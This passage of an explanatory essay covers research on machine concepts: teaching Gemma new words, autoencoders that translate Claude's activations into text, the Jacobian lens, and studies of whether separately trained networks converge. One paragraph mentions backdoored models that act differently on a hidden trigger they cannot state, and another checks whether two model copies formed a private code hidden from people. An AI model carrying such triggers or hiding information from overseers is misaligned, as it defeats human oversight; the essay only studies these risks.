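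Their answer about "house" concedes a lot. If people could describe every machine concept in existing words, new words would make those concepts easier to think about but would not be necessary for understanding them. A word also doesn't provide understanding by itself, as the invented word "gloobish" showed earlier. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge this, and recommend choosing concepts that are just beyond what people currently understand but that they could learn with help. Their proposal is therefore mainly about concepts people can learn, and offers much less for any they never could.

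### Teaching a model a new word

The idea is easier to test in the other direction, by giving a model a new word. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a token to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and initially gave the token an unrelated word's embedding. They added requests such as "Give me a ~ answer", where "~" stands for the new word, to 700 questions and paired each request with answers of the kind they wanted.

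Training adjusted the new embedding to make Gemma more likely to give these answers and less likely to give its usual ones. Because the rest of the model stayed the same, the new word could only bring out abilities that Gemma already had.

One of the new words meant a one-sentence answer. Gemma's answers to the test questions normally averaged 42.9 sentences, compared with 1.2 for the answers in the training data. The new word closed 98% of this gap. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms, it replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "no", "lack" and "absence".

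When they asked for "a lack answer" instead, the average fell to 15.8 sentences, about 65% of the way from 42.9 to 1.2. They call this check plug-in evaluation, because it puts the model's own description in place of the new word. The table compares "lack" with other synonyms that Gemma gave for the same word when they worded the request slightly differently.

| Request | Average number of sentences | Share of the gap closed |
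|---|---|---|
| No added request | 42.9 | 0% |
| "a record answer" | 42.8 | 0% |
| "a declaration answer" | 21.5 | 51% |
| "a text answer" | 17.7 | 60% |
| "a lack answer" | 15.8 | 65% |
| "a statement answer" | 7.0 | 86% |

The word "lack" also worked in a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Hewitt and colleagues asked it for "lack" answers, the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated to another word but that has the same effect on models.

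The researchers describe the experiment as informal, and it did not include any people. A person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that the answer should leave things out. Some of the effect may have come from the form of the request. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a detailed answer", it wrote slightly less than usual, averaging 733 words instead of 778. The word "record" had no effect on length, so the form of the request can't explain everything. A better test would try many unrelated nouns and give the same requests to people.

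Some of the other synonyms probably came from the embedding's starting point. The embedding of a word for answers that use "like" as often as possible started as a copy of the one for "single", and Gemma's synonyms for the new word included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". None of these closed more than 2% of the gap. Longer descriptions worked much better. Gemma answered 12 questions about each word, and a stronger model turned the answers into an instruction. Across seven concepts, these instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for the new words.

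In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the training on Mistral 7B. Their word for a short answer cut the average from 303 words to 53, closing 95.5% of the gap, and its synonyms were ordinary words such as "brief" and "succinct". When they asked about a word for child-friendly answers, the model sometimes produced words that don't exist, such as "Poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that the model was failing to write the new word itself because it had rarely seen it in answers, and if so, "Poornessily" is not a name for a machine concept.

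Even if "lack" is a machine-only synonym, people already understand the concept behind it, a one-sentence answer. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a machine concept with a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Given this word, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when given five examples instead. People can understand the word's definition, but most would probably struggle to apply it, because they would have to tell which of two good answers Gemini would rate as more probable.

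### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers can also translate a model's activations into ordinary language and measure how much is lost. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this for three of Anthropic's Claude models. It uses two modified copies of the model. The first receives the activations for a single token and produces a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second attempts to reconstruct the original activations from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that make this reconstruction more accurate.

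The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained. Suppose the activations for "The anvil sank" are (1.5, 0.5, 3.0), and the average for all texts is (0.5, 0.5, 2.0). The squared distance between them is 1² + 0² + 1² = 2. If the second copy reconstructs (1.5, 0.5, 2.2) from the description, its squared error is 0.8² = 0.64. The description therefore explains 1 − 0.64/2 = 68% of the variance. Over many texts, the real systems explained 60–80%.

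The two copies might have developed a private code, in which the choice or order of words carried information that people could not see. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The second copy did only slightly worse each time, so it was mostly using the descriptions' meaning. The descriptions also probably did not rely heavily on machine-only synonyms, because a paraphrase or translation would often have replaced them.

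The descriptions also helped to predict behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", a description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to replace the rabbit and related words with a mouse and words to match. They then reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model by the difference. The model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and often used "mouse" or "house" instead, though the change worked only about half the time.

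But the descriptions often contained false details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable, and removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones. Readable descriptions are therefore a useful but not fully faithful guide to what the activations represent.

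### Words a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes a simpler method called the Jacobian lens. It improves on the logit lens, which treats activations from the middle of a network as if they came from the last layer. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would affect the last layer, for the current token and later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 texts. This gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in the activations, and moving in that direction makes the model more likely to use that token, now or later.

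When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

About 25 of these word directions were typically active at once, and together they never explained more than 10% of the variance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the SAE features outside them mostly concerned low-level grammar and bookkeeping.

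A concept can be missing from the lens even when people have a word for it. In one test, the model correctly continued a passage with an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the lens's top words. When the researchers asked the model beforehand which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared. The model used the distinction both times, but the word became active only when it was relevant to the question.

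The lens also works poorly for concepts that take more than one token to name. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, gives the example of twenty-two in a model that treats each digit as a separate token. The model may well have a direction for the number, but the lens has no single token to match it. The review describes the lens as a useful approximation that will miss some concepts and report others that aren't there.

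### What the translations leave out

The descriptions explained 60–80% of the variance and the word directions under 10%, mainly because a few paragraphs can express much more than a short list of words. Neither figure measures how much human language could express in principle. The descriptions kept improving as training continued, so more training would probably have captured some of what they missed.

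Variance is also a poor measure of importance. In one experiment, the researchers split Claude's representations of concepts such as "soccer" into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for 6–7% of the variance. But replacing it with the corresponding part for another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder. The size of a remainder therefore might not indicate how much it affects what a model reports.

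Suppose a description of a model's activations says that the text is a bread recipe and that an ingredient probably comes next. The information it omits might be noise that no later layer uses, an ordinary detail such as the last line being 40 characters long, or a distinction between recipes that the model uses but no baker has ever thought of. We can't tell which from the counting argument, because it shows only that distinctions of the last kind are possible.

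Researchers could check whether the information missing from a description is just noise by replacing the model's activations with ones reconstructed from the description. If the model's behaviour stayed the same on many different tasks, the missing information probably didn't matter. If the behaviour changed, they could allow longer descriptions and train the system for longer, and ordinary detail should gradually appear in the text. Anything that never appeared but still had a specific, repeatable effect would be a good candidate for a concept people lack.

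It would still be only a candidate, because a model may be unable to describe something that people would understand easily. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a backdoor, which makes them behave differently when a certain trigger appears. The trigger could be an ordinary phrase, yet such a model may be unable to state it even when other methods can detect it.

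## Whether separately trained networks arrive at the same concepts

A distinction that only one network draws may be an accident of how that network learned, but this is less likely if many networks draw it after learning from different data through different sensors. Williams's absolute conception, a description of the world that even alien investigators could reach, rests on a similar thought. Networks are not really such investigators, but researchers can train one network only on photographs and another only on text, then check whether both treat the same things as alike.

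When independent observers agree, they are probably right about what they saw. Agreement between separately trained networks is weaker evidence, because the networks often learn from the same human writing and have similar designs, either of which could explain why they agree.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. This model is roughly a representation of which events tend to occur together. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. Photographs and captions are like shadows of the same events, and a network that learns to predict either well enough might come to represent the events themselves.

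"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect separately trained networks to arrive at similar representations. The more tasks a network can do, the fewer representations would work well for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proves that networks trained on different kinds of data can learn the same similarities in an idealised world. The proof covers some networks that learn to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. In the best such network, the similarity between two observations is, up to a constant, the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than chance would predict. If thunder is 50 times as likely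 within a minute of lightning as at a random moment, the similarity is log 50, or about 3.9. That ratio is the same whether a network is trained on images of the flash or on the word "lightning", so both networks learn the same similarity.

The proof requires every event to have exactly one picture and one description, which is not true of real data. If people seldom mention thunder after lightning because readers will assume it, the ratio in text will be below 50. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and doubt that language can fully describe the experience of watching a solar eclipse or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

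### Counting shared neighbours

To test the hypothesis on real networks, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then calculated what share of the ten neighbours appeared in both lists. The average over all the picture-caption pairs is the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap.

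Here is the calculation for five items and two neighbours each, with invented neighbours:

| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | tomato, fire engine | banana, tomato | 0.5 |
| Tomato | apple, fire engine | apple, banana | 0.5 |
| Banana | yellow taxi, apple | apple, tomato | 0.5 |
| Fire engine | yellow taxi, tomato | yellow taxi, tomato | 1 |
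| Yellow taxi | fire engine, banana | fire engine, apple | 0.5 |

The average is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.6, which is only slightly above chance. Each item has four possible neighbours, so two lists of two chosen at random would overlap by 0.5 on average. With ten neighbours among 1,024 items, the overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues found an overlap of at most 0.16 between a vision model and a language model. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to overlap more with vision models, which is the main evidence for convergence. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

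### Shuffled pairs and larger samples

Some measures of similarity give high scores even to unrelated networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes, both of which raise scores more for larger networks. First, for measures that compare all the items at once, chance similarity grows with the number of activations in a layer. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score, so deeper networks are more likely to score high by chance.

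To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. They then measured how far the real score exceeded a threshold that only about 5% of shuffled scores would pass. Suppose two small networks score 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and two large ones score 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40:

small networks: (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20

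large networks: (0.50 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.17

The large networks looked more alike before the correction but look slightly less alike after it.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common global measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all the items at once. Its scores correlated at 0.86 with how capable the language models were before the correction, and at 0.45 afterwards. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, the pairs overlapped more in which items were neighbours, but did not become more similar in how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

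Even the agreement about neighbours may be fairly coarse. The ten nearest of 1,024 items are about the nearest 1%, and in such a small collection an item's neighbours may not be very like it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore compared a vision model and a language model on much larger collections:

| | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the ten nearest neighbours | 0.135 | 0.008 |
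| Overlap of the single nearest neighbour | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Koepke and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the vision model can find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so both find good matches but not the same one. Two vision models, or two language models, still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. The overlap between vision and language models also stayed stable when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items at every collection size, which means 150,000 neighbours among 15 million items.

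They also tested whether the trend had continued in newer language models. The newer models' overlap with vision had levelled off when ability was measured with tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued when ability was measured with two older tests that are closer to predicting text.

Koepke and colleagues had a model describe photographs in up to 500 words. Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. Agreement then reached 83–92% of the level between vision models on a measure that depends mostly on broad groupings, and 51–58% on one that takes account of the full order of similarities. Koepke and colleagues compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that every animal lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*, such as the bat's world of echoes.

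Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply to both criticisms in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They also found that overlap between vision and language models fell in larger collections, from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. At least part of this fall comes from a stricter test, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection, and matching them requires finer agreement. Koepke and colleagues make much the same point about the measure, so the disagreement is mostly about whether coarse agreement counts as convergence. Coarse agreement isn't enough if convergence means arriving at the same representation.

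Shi and colleagues reply to Gröger and colleagues that, when networks are compared by their best layer, the layers with the highest chance similarity can set the threshold for the whole comparison, even if the real agreement is in other layers. In one family of language models, the correction for chance changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, the correlation kept its original sign in all four families. However, two of the families had only three sizes each, and another standard way of scaling the activations changed one correlation from 0.70 to −1.00. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right.

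Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text seem to form the same broad groups, such as cars and birds, but they often arrange the items within each group differently. This doesn't necessarily mean that they understand cars differently, since a photograph shows a car's pose and a caption rarely mentions it.

### What a matching pattern represents

On a relational reading, what a concept represents depends on its relations to other concepts, so two networks that agreed perfectly about which things are alike would share concepts. Landau and Keren (2026) object in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that matching similarities do not determine what any internal state represents.

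A puzzle adapted from Fodor concerns a state that normally occurs when a network receives a picture of a dog, but also occurs when the picture shows a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "dog, or horse in poor light". If a second network has a matching state that occurs for the same pictures, comparing the two networks will not settle which of these the state represents.

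The networks' states could also represent something closer to their inputs. The vision model's state might represent the patterns dogs leave in photographs, and the language model's state the way people write about dogs. The two would still match to some extent, because real dogs influence both the photographs and the writing. So a match is evidence that both networks track something outside their particular kind of data, but a state can track something without representing it. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the network uses the state, and how this contributes to success or failure at a task.

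Different language models can contain the same information without necessarily using it. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, trained probes to predict from one model's activations whether it would solve a problem, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions from the activations changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers, depending on the test.

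Usama and Chang also found that models can agree more on problems most of them fail than on problems most of them solve. They gave 800 problems to 14 language models and used CKA to measure how similar the models' activations were. The average score was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Mathematics was the only subject in which the models agreed more on the problems they solved (0.89 against 0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, but many ways to answer a question about science or everyday life. This fits Huh and colleagues' argument that a demanding task can be solved in fewer ways, though the argument may apply more to some subjects than to others.

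Networks show some agreement even before training. In another comparison, by Usama and Chang, models with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity, while trained models scored 0.612. They attribute much of the convergence to the models' shared design. They did not calibrate the scores as Gröger and colleagues recommend, so part of the 0.864 may be chance similarity. But any agreement that exists before training cannot come from what the networks learned about the world.

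### Molecules and materials

Scientific models are a better test, because many of them learn little or nothing from human writing and researchers can compare their predictions with physical quantities. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some receive a molecule as a string of letters and symbols showing which atoms are connected, and others receive the positions of its atoms in space. The two kinds agreed more about small molecules than vision and language models had agreed about pictures and captions in the original study.

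Among models that predict a material's energy, the more accurate ones had representations closer to those of the most accurate model. The models seem to be converging on something real, because a model could not lower its error just by resembling other models.

However, the correct energies came from computer simulations based on physicists' approximate theories, and most of the energy models had been trained on such simulations. Models trained on the same dataset also resembled each other more than models with the same design did. The models might therefore have been converging partly on the approximations in those theories.

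Edamadaka and colleagues then tested the materials models on large molecules unlike those in their training data. Nearly all of the models predicted the molecules' energies badly, yet they represented almost the same information because they had all left out the same important details. On small molecules, one model predicted the energies well, but its representations were unlike those of the other accurate models.

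### Galaxies through two telescopes

Astronomers can observe the same galaxy with instruments that record different kinds of light, and they have independent estimates of its properties. Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) used these observations and estimates in *The Platonic Universe* to test eleven families of models, most of which had learned from ordinary pictures rather than images of galaxies. They trained probes to predict each galaxy's mass, how fast it forms stars relative to its mass, and its redshift (how much its light has stretched on the way here, which indicates its distance).

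Larger models generally did better. The correlation between size and accuracy was 0.589 for images from a ground-based telescope and 0.508 for images from the James Webb Space Telescope. More accurate models were also more alike in which galaxies they placed near each other, but not in how they arranged the galaxies overall. This supports Gröger and colleagues' version of the hypothesis.

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026), tested whether neighbourhood agreement means that a property is represented the same way in both cases. In all 139 comparisons, which used 36 models, the neighbours matched better than chance at some layer. The researchers then trained probes to predict redshift from one telescope's images and tested them on the other's. On the usual scale, where always guessing the average scores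 0, the probes averaged 0.503 on images from the telescope they were trained on. On the other telescope's images, every score was negative, with a median of −1.43.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose three galaxies have redshifts of 0, 1 and 2, and a network has two activations for each:

first telescope: (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0)

second telescope: (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2)

The distances between the galaxies are the same in both rows. A probe that reads the first activation predicts redshift exactly for the first telescope, but predicts 0 every time for the second. Its squared errors on the second add up to 0 + 1 + 4 = 5, compared with 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 for always guessing the average, so its score is 1 − 5/2 = −1.5.

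The second row still contains the redshifts, and a new probe could read them. Duraphe and colleagues chose a strict test that allowed no adjustment between telescopes. Their result suggests that the models represent redshift differently depending on which telescope took the picture, whereas astronomers mean the same thing by "redshift" whichever telescope they use.

When Duraphe and colleagues removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, the properties that astronomers would have checked first, most of the agreement between the networks' neighbours remained. The remaining agreement could come from something ordinary, such as a galaxy's shape or the angle we see it from, or from a pattern that astronomers have no name for. The measure of agreement cannot distinguish these possibilities.

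### Natural latents

All these studies test for agreement after training. Another approach is to work out mathematically when two thinkers must be able to translate each other's concepts. Making all the same predictions does not guarantee that they can, because, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out, two theories can make identical predictions using very different ideas.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who each explain their observations with latent variables, meaning quantities they infer but do not observe. A latent variable is natural for two sets of observations if it meets two conditions:

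- *Mediation.* Once you know the variable, one set of observations tells you nothing more about the other.
- *Redundancy.* You can work out the variable from either set alone.

Suppose a bent coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, and someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. If you don't know the chance of heads, seeing 704 heads in the first batch helps you predict the second. If you already know it, the first batch doesn't help you any further, so the chance of heads satisfies mediation. You can also estimate it well from either batch alone, so it approximately satisfies redundancy. It wouldn't if each batch had only two flips, because two flips are too few for a good estimate.

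The main theorem assumes that two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations, and that each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Alice can then calculate her variable from every such variable Bob might have if and only if hers is natural.

The proof has two parts. First, if Alice's variable is natural, each set of observations determines it, so the two sets share that information. Bob's variable must contain any information they share, because otherwise one set would still help predict the other after Bob's variable was known. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's. Second, if Bob could use any variable that satisfies mediation, he could use either set of observations as his variable. Alice can therefore be sure of a translation only if each set alone determines her variable, which is the redundancy condition.

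If Alice tracks the chance of heads and Bob tracks the odds, she can convert his odds of 7 to 3 into 7/(7 + 3) = 70%. If Bob's variable also includes the coin's weight, she can ignore the weight, but he can't work out the weight from her figure. Translation is guaranteed to work in both directions only if both variables are natural.

The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider someone who only notes which side came up more often in a batch. Before the flips, every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The two batches usually have the same majority side, except when the coin is nearly fair. Given one batch, the average uncertainty about the other's majority is 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Their theorem implies that someone who knows the chance of heads has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

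Temperature is a more familiar example. In a container of gas that has settled, any sizeable portion has nearly the same temperature, and once you know it, examining one portion in detail teaches you almost nothing more about a distant one. This helps explain why temperature depends less on a point of view than "hot" does. Investigators could sample different parts of the gas, describe it in different terms, and still convert between their measurements.

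The theorem's assumptions are demanding, however. The two agents must already make the same predictions about the same observations and divide those observations up in the same way. A bat and a person don't start with the same observations, and neither do a network that sees photographs and one that reads captions. Natural latents also don't always exist. Even when they do, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. If Alice were a person and Bob a large network, the calculation might be far too complicated for her to carry out or learn from.

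A natural latent can also depend on human senses. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with the colour of a bicycle, which you can work out from any small patch of its frame in a photograph. Two agents given that photograph might both track the colour. But an ordinary camera records colour only as finely as human eyes need, so the photograph may leave out differences that another animal would see. The agents agree because they use the same photograph, which already reflects a human viewpoint.

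### Agreement that comes from people

Huh and colleagues' work on colour shows how networks can converge on a human point of view. They found that arranging colours by how often they occur together in photographs gives roughly the same result as arranging colour words by how often they occur together in text, and that both arrangements resemble the one people perceive. They present this as evidence of convergence on reality. But people chose the words, and engineers designed the cameras to suit human eyes. Human colour vision therefore shaped both kinds of data, so they do not provide two independent viewpoints.

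Training on shared writing can have the same effect. When models listed what came to mind for abstract nouns, they resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Features that a model uses in several languages are good evidence that it doesn't depend on one language's words, but people wrote the text in all of those languages. Huh and colleagues mention another human influence, that researchers often set out to build systems that think like people. These researchers may have abandoned designs that would have led to different concepts.

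Even if the agreement between networks didn't come from people, it might be about something people can't understand. For example, the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied transferred from one network to another, although people couldn't see them. If every network of a certain size drew some distinction too complex for a human mind, that distinction wouldn't depend on any one network's viewpoint, but we still couldn't grasp it. Williams's alien investigators might likewise agree with one another and be unable to explain to us what they agreed on.

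To use agreement between networks as evidence that their concepts are neutral, researchers would need to vary each possible source of a viewpoint separately. They could simulate a world with its own physical laws and no human text, then train networks of different designs on it through different artificial senses. One might receive echoes, another heat, and a third the forces on a moving probe. Comparing untrained copies would show how much of the agreement came from the design alone. Duraphe and colleagues also suggest altering features that two networks appear to share, to see whether both networks' behaviour changes in corresponding ways.

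If a distinction appeared under every combination of network design and sense, and changing it had matching effects each time, it would probably not depend on any one viewpoint. Because the researchers would know the laws of the simulated world, they could also check whether the networks were right or had all missed the same thing.
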